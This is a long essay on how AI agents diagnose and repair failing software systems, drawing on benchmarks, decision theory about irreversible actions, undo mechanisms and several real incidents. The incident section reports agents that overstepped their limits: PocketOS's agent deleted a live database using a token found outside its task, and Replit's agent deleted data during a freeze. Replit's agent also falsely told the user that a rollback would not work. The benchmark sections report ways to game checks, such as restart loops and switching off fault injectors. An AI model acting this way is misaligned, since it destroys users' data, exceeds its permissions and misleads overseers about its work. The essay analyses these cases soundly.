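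A test by Replay, a company that sells a tool for recording web applications, comes closer to the conditions of an outage. An agent with a recording can see what the application was doing at any moment of a failure. This is especially useful for intermittent faults, because the failure has to happen only once. Hackett's *Web Debug Bench* reports results on 177 bugs that arose when AI agents built web applications. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent with recordings and 61 percent without. Without recordings, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 68 percent and Gemini 3 scored 48 percent.

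Replay's interest in the result and the test's design are both reasons to discount the 15-point gain. An agent using Replay's tool wrote the answer key, so the test could include only bugs for which the tool had led to an explanation that the judges accepted. Two of the judges, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were also being tested. The agents without recordings had only the code and an error message, so the test doesn't compare recordings with an ordinary debugger. Hackett also removed 255 bugs that every agent had consistently solved. With those included, the scores would be about 90 and 84 percent, a gap of 6 points.

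One of the 177 bugs is in an application for a veterinary practice, where old data from the server sometimes overwrites a follow-up date that a user has set. Claude Code found the cause in all three attempts with a recording of the failure and in none without one, when it blamed the server's code instead. Codex found it in one of three attempts. On other bugs, Claude Code jumped to a conclusion and missed the cause even with a complete recording.

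## Choosing an action that may do harm

At some point the agent has to stop checking and change something. In SREGym, Clark and colleagues found that agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before first attempting mitigation. The attempt may fix the failure or make matters worse, and according to the third premise, this risk is part of what makes repair harder than construction.

Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1995) open *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* with the example of a report that won't print. The person at the printer wants the report, and a diagnosis is only a means to getting it. They therefore want a troubleshooting program to choose the sequence of checks and repairs that gets the device working at the lowest expected cost. One option is to call in an expert who charges a fee but is certain to fix the device.

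### Probability over cost

Suppose exactly one part of a device is faulty. Part i is the faulty one with probability pᵢ, checking it costs Cᵢ, and repairing it costs Rᵢ. If the troubleshooter checks the parts in order and repairs the faulty one on finding it, the expected cost is

Σᵢ [(1 − p₁ − … − pᵢ₋₁) Cᵢ + pᵢ Rᵢ]

The troubleshooter makes a check only if every earlier part was sound. The total repair cost is the same in any order, so only the cost of the checks matters. If parts 1 and 2 are checked one after the other, starting with part 1 makes the check on part 2 unnecessary with probability p₁, which saves p₁C₂ on average. The opposite order saves p₂C₁. Part 1 should therefore go first if p₁C₂ > p₂C₁, or equivalently if p₁/C₁ > p₂/C₂. This gives the rule of Heckerman and colleagues that parts should be checked in decreasing order of probability divided by cost.

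In the web shop, checking the free disk space scores 0.2 per minute (a probability of 0.2 divided by one minute), the network test scores 0.1, and testing the release in a private copy scores 0.05. Ranking by information gain per minute gave the same order but took more arithmetic. The rule also works for parts that the troubleshooter can replace but not inspect, with C as the cost of replacing the part and seeing whether the device works.

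The worked example in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* assumes that finding out whether the device works is free, and that no action's cost depends on what came before it. The rule also requires a single fault and checks that give definite answers. Outages often break these assumptions. Two faults may be active at once, and finding out whether a fix worked can take a month if the fault is intermittent.

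The larger gap is that the rule counts only the time and money each action takes. It assumes that a failed repair leaves the device exactly as broken as before, which is usually true of a printer. A troubleshooter could add each action's expected harm to its cost, and the rule would still hold as long as the harm didn't affect the other actions. But deleting the shop's database would prevent an agent from repairing it later, so the agent has to compare whole plans rather than single actions.

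### Rolling back or recreating

Suppose the agent at the web shop can either roll back the latest release or delete the shop's whole environment (servers, settings and storage) and recreate it from a template. Each action takes 5 minutes. The rollback fixes the failure with probability 0.5. Recreating the environment fixes it with probability 0.7, because it would clear a full disk as well as a bad release. If the chosen action fails, engineers need another 60 minutes to restore service.

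Rolling back takes 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 minutes on average, and recreating takes 5 + 0.3 × 60 = 23 minutes, so on these figures the agent should recreate the environment.

Now suppose the environment has a probability h of holding the only copy of the shop's orders, and that losing them would be as bad as 10,000 minutes of outage, or about a week. The expected loss from recreating the environment is then equivalent to 23 + 10,000h minutes of outage. This exceeds the 35 minutes for rolling back when h is above 0.12 percent, so an agent that is 99.8 percent sure that another copy exists should still roll back.

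Few agents or people can estimate a probability that finely. An agent may have read a settings file that schedules a nightly backup, but the file doesn't show that the backup has been running. Confidence is a poor guide, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's live database had assumed its command was safe. The calculation also treats the rollback as harmless, although it could remove a security patch or restore a version that can't read a changed database.

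### Keeping options open

The agent can try more than one action. If it rolls back first and that fails, it can still recreate the environment, whereas recreating the environment first could lose the orders and leave the agent with no other option.

Suppose recreating would cure every failure that rolling back would, plus some others. After a failed rollback, it would then work 40 percent of the time (0.2 ÷ 0.5). That makes three plans:

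| Plan | Expected minutes, ignoring data loss | Chance that the agent deletes the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Recreate at once | 23 | 100% |
| Roll back, then recreate if that fails | 25.5 | 50% |
| Roll back only | 35 | 0% |

The middle plan is best when h is between 0.05 and 0.19 percent. It takes two and a half minutes longer than recreating immediately and halves the risk to the data.

A check can help much more. Suppose h is 1 percent, and the agent could find out for certain in two minutes whether another copy exists. Without the check, its best plan is to roll back, which takes 35 minutes. With the check, it can recreate safely 99 percent of the time and roll back otherwise, for an average of about 25 minutes including the check. This saves about 10 minutes, and the check would still be worthwhile if it took 11 minutes.

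Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this benefit while studying whether to develop wilderness. The option that keeps both choices available has extra value when the other option is irreversible, its consequences are uncertain, and the decision-maker can learn more by waiting. Economists call this quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk.

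OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which an owner can clear a forest for farming now or wait one period and decide once the forest's value is known. Clearing it after the wait yields total benefits of 140. Keeping it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can choose the better option in either case, so at even odds waiting is worth 230. Committing today to keep the forest forever is worth 190. Clearing it now therefore makes sense only if that is worth more than 230, not just more than 190.

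Economists disagree about how general the effect is. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say that the original result covers all-or-nothing decisions and simple linear benefits, even when waiting has a cost. Later work suggested that the effect often fails to hold when people can choose how much to invest, but Narain and colleagues argue that such failures are rare. The dispute hardly affects the web shop, because deleting an environment is an all-or-nothing decision.

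Waiting can also be the wrong choice. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if no new information will arrive, and that it can do irreversible damage of its own. Its example is global warming, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable costs but allows more warming. The shop would face the same problem if the new release were overwriting customers' addresses with blanks. If every minute of the outage destroyed data worth another six minutes, the threshold for recreating the environment instead of rolling back would rise sevenfold, to 0.84 percent. The agent should first look for a reversible action that stops the damage, such as taking the shop offline. This would lose sales but give the agent time to check for another copy of the orders.

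### Undo and retry in Stratus

Being able to undo an action reduces the loss if it does harm. If the shop had a backup that engineers could restore in 30 minutes, deleting the environment would add 30 minutes instead of 10,000. The threshold would rise from 0.12 percent to 40 percent, so acting could be reasonable even if the agent were wrong quite often.

Restoring an old copy discards whatever users have done since it was made. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system that avoids most of this loss by taking regular snapshots and keeping a log of user requests. After a mistake, the operator rewinds the whole system to a snapshot and repairs it, and the system then replays the logged requests. Because the log holds requests rather than their results, the repaired system can correctly process mail that a faulty filter had thrown away.

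Stratus, one of the agents in SREGym, can undo its own attempts at mitigation. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for its cause, but neither can change the system. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a fix, and an undo agent reverses it if it doesn't help. An ordinary program decides which agent acts next, so that only one can change the system at a time.

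Stratus treats each attempt as a transaction, a group of commands that it either keeps or reverses as a whole. It first records the state of the system and a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score has not risen, Stratus keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent works backwards through a list of the commands, returning each affected component to its recorded state. Stratus then tries another plan, with at most nine retries.

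Two of Chen and colleagues' examples show why Stratus waits until the end of an attempt to judge it. In one, the agent moves programs off a bad machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so Stratus keeps the change. In the other, the agent stops a service and installs a faulty version of it, which raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Stratus reverses the change, returning severity to 15. Since no attempt can end with higher severity than it started with, a series of attempts can't either.

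This guarantee covers only the state of the system between attempts, so customers still experience the 30. It also covers only harm that the severity formula measures. An agent that deleted a table of old invoices might trigger no alert, break no service commitment and leave every machine healthy, and Stratus would keep the change. The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make that likely, Stratus blocks commands that it can't reverse and replaces some others with safer versions, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

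Chen and colleagues tested Stratus with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two older sets of incidents:

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab, 13 problems (%) | ITBench, 18 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 15.4 | 11.1 |
| Retries without undo | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| Retries with undo | 69.2 | 50.0 |

On AIOpsLab, an agent that could retry from the state its last attempt had left solved one more problem than it did with a single attempt. When it could also undo its changes, it solved another six. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed fixes make a system progressively harder to repair. The best competing agent solved 46.2 percent of the problems, in about a quarter of the time and at a quarter of the cost of the agent with undo.

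Undo made no difference on ITBench. In eight of its problems, restarting the affected programs made the injected fault disappear, so Stratus rarely did anything that needed reversing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix real faults. The evidence that undo helps a repair succeed therefore comes from six problems on one other benchmark.

With newer models the advantage is much smaller. In SREGym without disturbances, Stratus restored service in only eight more of its 270 runs than Claude Code with the same model, Sonnet 4.6. Clark and colleagues attribute this lead to undo and retry, but with disturbances Stratus fell 15 points behind Claude Code. This may be because an unrelated crash during an attempt raises the severity, which causes Stratus to reverse a good fix. That is only a guess, because Stratus showed no such drop with Kimi K2.5. The test graded the final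 state of each system and not the damage along the way, so it doesn't show whether Claude Code's failed attempts left things worse.

### What undo cannot cover

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent believes from what it has changed. A program can always restore an agent's earlier beliefs by cutting its record back to an earlier point, but it can restore the outside world only in part. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a middle category, actions that a second action can compensate for without erasing them. It warns against giving users the illusion that everything is reversible. In the web shop, the limits look like this:

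| Action | What the agent can restore | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | The old setting | Orders that failed in the meantime |
| Return the database to its state at 14:05 | The data as of 14:05 | Later orders, unless a log of them exists |
| Restart a server | A running server | Anything held only in memory, including evidence of the fault |
| Tell customers by email that their orders are canceled | Nothing, though it can send a correction | Customers who have already bought elsewhere |
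| Delete the last backup | Nothing | The backup, and the ability to undo later mistakes |

Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that once the wrong person has read an email, nobody can make it unread. Rubrik, a security company, sells a tool that reverses agents' changes to files, databases and settings. But one of its managers told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake*, 2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo.

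Systems can sometimes postpone the irreversible step. Brown and Patterson's email system waits about four hours before it finally rejects a message that it can't deliver. The sender gets a provisional notice straight away, and the operator can use the delay to correct a wrong setting and deliver the message. A shop could hold cancellation emails in the same way.

Undoing an agent's actions gets harder when several systems or people are involved. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes a task in which an agent edits files, adds records to a database, changes settings and calls an outside web service. Each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way or not at all, and according to the paper, nobody has studied how to coordinate rollback across them when a single agent has acted on them all. If two agents work at once, reversing one agent's changes must not reverse the other's. Stratus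 avoids this problem by allowing only one agent to write at a time, but it can't stop an engineer from changing the same settings during an outage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that rollback is the rarest capability in the agent systems it covers, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

### Permissions, backups and judgment

One objection is that this relies too heavily on the agent's judgment. If a company keeps good backups and prevents agents from destroying data, their skill at weighing risks matters much less. miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, contrasts training agents to prefer reversible actions with building systems in which irreversible actions are impossible or need special permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) takes the second approach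 and requires explicit authorization for any action that no later action can compensate for.

The objection is largely right for rare disasters. No agent can reliably tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 0.2 percent risk, and permission rules don't depend on that ability. Much of Stratus's safety comes from such rules, which would work equally well with a careless model.

But rules also block useful work. Stratus can't chain commands or use loops, because nobody could check every expression an agent might write, so it loses harmless commands along with dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues also admit that their rules may miss some destructive actions. Often the same command can either repair a system or damage it. Deleting old files is a sensible fix for a full disk, but with one wrong folder name the same command deletes the orders.

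Requiring a person's approval takes time and moves the judgment to someone who still has to find out whether another copy of the orders exists. On the figures above, with a 1 percent risk, the agent should wait for a reliable answer only if it will arrive within about 12 minutes. Otherwise, the agent should roll back without asking.

Permissions also don't help an agent choose among the actions it is allowed to take. In SREGym, even the best pairing of agent and model failed to restore service in about a fifth of runs, and forbidding more commands would not have shown it which action to take.

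Backups have a similar limit, because someone has to know that they work. A 1 percent chance that the shop's backup is unusable raises the expected loss from deleting the environment from 30 minutes to about 130 minutes, and lowers the threshold for recreating it from 40 percent to about 9 percent. Programmers who build in a private copy rarely need this calculation, because their tools routinely record earlier versions. An agent repairing a live system has that protection only if someone set it up before the outage.

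## Fixes that remove the symptom but not the cause

If engineers have good backups and can restart a system, roll it back or rebuild it, perhaps nobody needs to diagnose it, and it hardly matters that agents find diagnosis difficult.

Chen and colleagues point out that engineers can move a faulty machine's work to a healthy one without learning which component broke. On-call engineers usually restore service before they look for the cause, but according to Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?*, the incident isn't over until they have done both.

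*Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026) adds that responders act on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging. It gives the example of an April 2026 outage at the social media company Bluesky. A new internal service was sending lists of 15,000 to 20,000 items in a single message, and each item triggered its own network connection. The server ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections use. The resulting flood of error messages used up its memory until the operating system shut the program down. Before the engineers found the cause, they ended the outage by making each connection pick a random local address, which multiplied the available combinations of address and port. They removed this workaround after fixing the underlying problem.

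The workaround still required a partial diagnosis, since nobody would spread connections over more addresses without suspecting a shortage of ports. Restarting a program requires much less understanding of the fault.

### Restarting by design

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering from a crash. The off switch is outside the program, so it works even if the program's own code fails. Ordinary recovery code seldom runs and is often unreliable, but in a crash-only program it runs at every start, which should expose its bugs. Restarting is also quick enough that a supervising program can restart any component that may have failed, without first confirming that it has.

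Restarting a program is safe only if its lasting data is in a separate store, such as a database, and each request carries everything a fresh copy of the program needs to continue, including whether the request is safe to repeat. For example, repeating a request to show a customer's basket does no harm, but repeating a request to charge their card could charge them twice.

In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested restarting individual components on an auction site with 500 simulated users. Restarting one component took less than a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. On average, 78 requests failed during a component restart and 3,917 during a process restart. When the busiest component was faulty, 102 requests failed in the first second, so spending that second on diagnosis lost more requests than an average component restart, which might have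 made the diagnosis unnecessary. Fifty component restarts lost about as many requests as one process restart (50 × 78 = 3,900), so a monitoring program could restart the wrong component 49 times out of 50 and leave users no worse off than if it had restarted the whole process.

Many companies now treat whole servers this way. Engineers delete a broken server rather than repair it, and a program creates another from a written description of what the server should contain. Kubernetes, which manages the programs in SREGym, works similarly. It continually compares what is running with a recorded description and corrects any difference.

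Sometimes nobody needs to find the cause. Candea and colleagues mention that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day to recover memory that faulty programs had failed to release. If the web shop's checkout had such a leak and needed a 20-second restart every day, it would be down for about two hours a year. If the shop ran two copies of the program and restarted them at different times, customers might not notice, and the shop could reasonably leave the leak unfixed.

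### When restarting fails

A restart doesn't correct data that the fault has already damaged. Candea and colleagues injected 26 kinds of fault into the auction site. For 19 of them, either restarting part of the application got the site serving everyone again or the fault cleared by itself. But in the worst case, four of those 19 also left wrong data in the database that had to be corrected by hand. All four involved values that looked valid, such as identity numbers swapped between two users. Empty or impossible values usually caused an immediate error and left no damage that needed manual repair. Candea and colleagues distinguish resuscitation, which means serving users again, from recovery, which also requires a completely correct database. They note that some banks settle for resuscitation during the day and correct their records in the evening.

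Rebuilding also fails when the fault is in the description. In the SREGym problem with the missing front-end setting, for example, every new copy of the front end will lack the setting if the recorded description omits it. Restoring an earlier version would help, but someone has to suspect the description and know which version was good. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex still favored a command that restarts programs, which made up 29 to 40 percent of their changes to the system. Stratus more often edited the settings.

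Third, whatever triggered the failure may come back. In SREGym's retry storms, restarting the application might clear the backlog of requests, but the short time limit and the 30 retries would remain, so the next shortage of processor time could cause another storm. Candea and Fox warn that resending requests to a component while it recovers can overload it and make it fail again. Something similar could happen at the shop if a malformed order crashed the checkout and the system automatically resent failed orders. Each new copy of the checkout would then crash on the same order.

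Choosing between a restart, a rollback and extra servers also takes some diagnosis. In *ARBITER* (2026), researchers released a slow version of one program in a test social network. Adding servers would have treated only the symptom, and the correct fix was to roll back the release. In one variant, the new version paused before answering, so high processor use, the usual sign of overload, never appeared.

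Figures from real outages suggest that no single remedy covers most cases. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) studied 152 severe incidents at a large cloud service. Engineers mitigated 22.4 percent of them with a rollback, according to *How to fight production incidents* (2023), a set of slides about the study. Tian and colleagues cite the same study as finding that bugs in code or settings caused 39.5 percent of the incidents. Rollbacks suit these faults best, so even they must often have needed another remedy.

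In SRE-Marathon, a fixed table of remedies repaired very few faults. The agents that diagnosed first also repaired very few, and all of them had only minutes per fault.

### The restart loop on ITBench

Restarting can look more effective than it is if a benchmark checks only whether the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems, or 44 percent, without fixing the defect. The loop uses no language model and no evidence about the fault. Stratus, which diagnosed each failure and could retry, scored only slightly higher, at 50 percent.

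A restart that lets customers buy things again has still mitigated the outage, and agents in SREGym often managed this after a wrong diagnosis too. But a cleared alert isn't evidence that the fault has gone. An engineer who thinks it is will close the incident, and nobody will look for the defect until it causes another outage.

Benchmarks can also reward agents for stopping the fault injection instead of repairing the system. Clark and colleagues say that agents can see the programs that inject faults in ITBench and AIOpsLab, and could switch them off. Some benchmarks use tools that create symptoms directly, such as by dropping network messages, so the only possible fix is to stop the tool. SREGym hides its fault injectors. It grades a mitigation by checking the live system, including whether users' requests succeed, and ignores alerts. For retry storms, it monitors the system long enough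 to detect a relapse.

### Rewriting code instead of correcting it

Language models can also avoid diagnosis when they repair code by rewriting the faulty part. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how often they do this. The researchers started with working programs, planted one to four single-line faults in each, and kept only faults that made the tests fail. They asked nine models to fix the programs with as few changes as possible.

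Each attempt was scored on whether the program passed its tests, the share of faults the model fixed (recall), and the share of its edits that were necessary (precision). If a model changes ten lines to fix a fault that needed one, its precision is 10 percent. However, a model doesn't lose points for a correct fix that is two lines longer than the shortest one.

A second set of problems has faults that span several lines, some of them in files from real projects. The table gives some of the results for both sets.

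| Model | Faults | Tests passed (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | Single-line | 79.0 | 71.2 | 45.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single-line | 78.1 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | Single-line | 76.1 | 71.7 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single-line | 75.7 | 81.4 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 85.1 | 85.6 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 84.3 | 83.0 | 60.9 |
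| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 75.8 | 83.4 | 77.8 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76 percent of the tests, but at least 55 percent of their edits were unnecessary. Other models passed about as many tests with far fewer unnecessary edits, and the newer models in the table are more precise. The researchers also removed 1,838 problems that nearly every model solved perfectly, which lowered the single-line scores.

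When models were told they could fix the programs however they liked, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20 percent. Letting models see the test results and try again helped them pass more tests but didn't make their edits more precise. Even Claude Code reached only about 50 percent precision.

In a sample of patches that passed the tests but contained unnecessary changes, about 67 percent altered blocks of code that were already correct, and only 8 percent replaced the whole program. Among the patches that failed, the most common type (39 percent) fixed every original fault but introduced a new one.

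Rewriting a short function unnecessarily usually does little harm beyond taking up a reviewer's time. A new version that behaves the same way is just as good, and the old one is still in the project's history. In a larger system, other code may rely on details that no test covers, and every changed line adds to the risk of breaking it.

A database is different because its contents can't be rebuilt from its description. Suppose the shop's checkout fails because the orders table stores delivery dates in the wrong format. An agent could convert the dates, or it could delete the table and create a new one with the right format. After the second fix, customers could order again, and any test that places an order and reads it back would pass. But every earlier order would be gone. Recall would be 100 percent because the agent fixed the only fault, so detecting the loss would require measuring what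 else the agent changed.

### Patches that pass the tests

To check a repair, engineers usually start by reproducing the failure. If an order that failed before the change now succeeds, and fails again when they revert it, the change is probably responsible. If they only see the order succeed once, the failure may have stopped for some other reason. A successful order on an engineer's own account is even weaker evidence because, as Hochstein notes, services often treat employees' accounts differently, for example by showing them new features early. Hochstein adds that companies sometimes check Downdetector, a public outage-reporting site, to learn whether their own customers are affected.

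After a fix, the test suite checks that the rest of the program still works, but only where somebody has written a test. Early research on automated repair showed that a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. In 2015 Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues examined the patches reported for three early repair programs, which searched for any change that passed the tests. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong, and most amounted to deleting functionality. The researchers then built a repair program that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the earlier programs.

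Language models write much better patches, but the tests used to check them are still weak. In 2025 You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu audited patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, written by three tools. They found that 7.8 percent of these patches failed the developers' full set of tests. Almost 30 percent behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and on inspection more than a quarter of those were certainly wrong. OpenAI's later audit of the same benchmark also found tests that reject correct fixes.

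*Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives a much lower estimate for its own problems, where 1.85 percent of the patches that passed were wrong. The two audits examined different models and used different methods, but the kind of problem probably explains much of the gap. The benchmark's programs are mostly short, and it includes only faults that the existing tests could detect. In a real system, the faults that reach customers are disproportionately the ones that tests miss, because engineers catch many of the others before release.

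Tests miss faults in new programs as well as in repairs. A builder who discovers a missed requirement can add it to the tests and try again, but someone repairing a live system also has to show that the failure won't return and that the repair caused no new damage.

### Watching for relapse and new damage

Engineers watch a system for a while after a change to find out whether the failure will return. SRE-Marathon counts a repair as successful if the service recovers and stays healthy. In one successful case, an agent rolled back a bad release of a shop's checkout in the 65th minute of the run. The service had recovered by the 70th minute and was still healthy in the 72nd, when the benchmark removed the fault.

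How long an agent needs to watch a system after a repair depends on the fault. Two minutes is probably enough for a release that fails as soon as it starts. It would be useless for a leak that takes six hours to fill the memory, because a restart would pass the same check without fixing the leak. An agent that skipped the diagnosis therefore doesn't know when it can stop watching. Hochstein points out that a working system always produces some errors, so a few errors after a repair don't show that the repair failed.

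New damage is harder to look for because it can be anywhere. In their experiment, Candea and colleagues sent every request to both the faulty auction site and a healthy copy on another machine, then compared the answers. None of their other checks could catch a silently altered bid. A real shop rarely has a second, healthy copy with the same customers and orders, but its engineers can still compare the data with a recent backup or test rules that should always hold, such as every payment having an order.

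Few figures have been published on how often agents cause damage. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, lists four agent systems for operations, all reportedly used in production. For one of them, DualLane, it gives an agent-caused error rate of 7.1 percent after more than a year of use. The company that runs DualLane also built it, and the review found no independent replication of any such result.

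### Stopping after the first bug

An agent can also fix a real fault, see a symptom disappear, and stop while related faults remain. Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026) describes two tasks where this happened. Both are from Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark on which the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 43.5 percent in August 2026.

In the first task, a program groups users' actions into visits and calculates totals for each visit. The agent gets three complaints like those an on-call engineer would receive: recent visits disappear when data arrives late, totals are wrong after two visits merge, and output stalls when some data sources are slower than others. A design document specifies how the program should behave. The faults lie in how the program's parts interact over time, so each function looks reasonable on its own, and fixing one fault can expose another.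 Agents reliably found a bug, but they often fixed the symptom that was easiest to reproduce and declared the job finished. Others mistook behavior that the design document required for a bug and changed it.

The second task shows why checking after each fix can mislead. The agent has to repair a monitoring program that should raise an alarm when the character of the data changes. Some of the program's faults have opposite effects, so correcting one can turn a monitor that raises false alarms into one that misses real changes. An agent that runs the full check then will see it fail and may conclude that its correct fix was wrong. Agents tended to repair the faults they could confirm with a single function call and leave those that required deciding what the monitor was supposed to do.

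Snorkel AI wrote both tasks and sells data for training agents on similar ones, and it doesn't say how many attempts ended this way. But Clark and colleagues saw the same tendency in SREGym, where agents facing several faults often drew partial conclusions. In one of their problems, an incomplete repair can pass a reasonable check. A wrong port number breaks a service that handles user identities, so customers' requests fail, and a separate mistake prevents a monitoring program from starting. After the port is corrected, every customer's request succeeds again, but the engineers still lack one of the tools they would need to notice the next failure.

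## Incidents in which agents made things worse

Much of the evidence that repair is risky for agents comes from a handful of well-known incidents in which an agent deleted something people still needed. But several of these agents were building or tidying up at the time, so not all of the incidents support the claim that repair is harder than construction.

### Two attempts at repair

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system expected. Without being asked, the agent tried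 to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the volume holding the live database and its backups was gone. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether the live environment shared the volume.

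The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway later recovered it. Railway's Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and Tom's Hardware also reported an apparently full recovery.

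The two companies disagree about some of the causes. Crane blames Cursor, whose advertised protections did nothing, and Railway, which deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab accepts part of this. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older interface that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Crane also says Railway's tokens can't be limited to particular operations or environments, whereas Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway didn't make the option obvious. Abdelwahab also says Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster. The Daily WTF criticizes the design of Railway's tokens but also questions PocketOS's decision to store one in its code.

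The agent was attempting a repair, which might have been reasonable in a real test copy because test data is usually disposable. The incident illustrates the difficulty of not knowing a system's prior state, since the agent didn't know what the volume contained, and the risk of doing harm on a live system. It is poor evidence that the range of possible faults is open-ended, because a credential mismatch is an ordinary fault and nothing in Crane's account suggests that the agent compared several explanations and chose the wrong one.

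The other apparent repair happened at Amazon. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 regions. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro was responsible. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro was working on its own when it met a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, but this time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

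Amazon denies that AI caused the outage. It blames "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It also says no customers contacted it about the outage, and denies the newspaper's claim that there was a second one. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

These accounts conflict less than Amazon's wording suggests. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete an environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro made that choice. If the employees are right, Kiro was attempting a repair and chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, the same option that would have been so risky for the web shop. That illustrates the risk of harm, but it illustrates an unknown prior state only if Kiro had no information that customers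 were using the environment, which is unclear from the public accounts. Outsiders also don't know what the original problem was, so they can't judge whether a rollback or a smaller change would have been enough.

### Building that ended in deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing a Replit agent that builds applications from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing was to be changed. Fortune, citing his posts, reported that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when some database queries came back empty.

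An empty result can mean that the data is missing, the query is wrong, or the program is connected to the wrong database. If the agent's explanation is right, it acted before it knew which of these was true. Although the project was a construction task, the empty result needed a diagnosis, and the agent skipped that step.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that still existed. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. Besides the risk of harm and the unknown prior state, the incident illustrates the difficulty of checking results, because the agent was wrong about the condition of the system after its own action.

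Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data while working in development and called this unacceptable. The only explanation for the deletion comes from the agent's own statements. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The DataTalks.Club incident of February 2026 also started as a construction task. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site's courses, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code to move a new, separate website to AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it has created. Claude advised keeping the new site in its own Terraform setup, but Grigorev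 added it to the one that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and started creating them all again. Grigorev saw the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked why, and Claude correctly answered that Terraform was running as if nothing existed. The diagnosis took one question. Grigorev then told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

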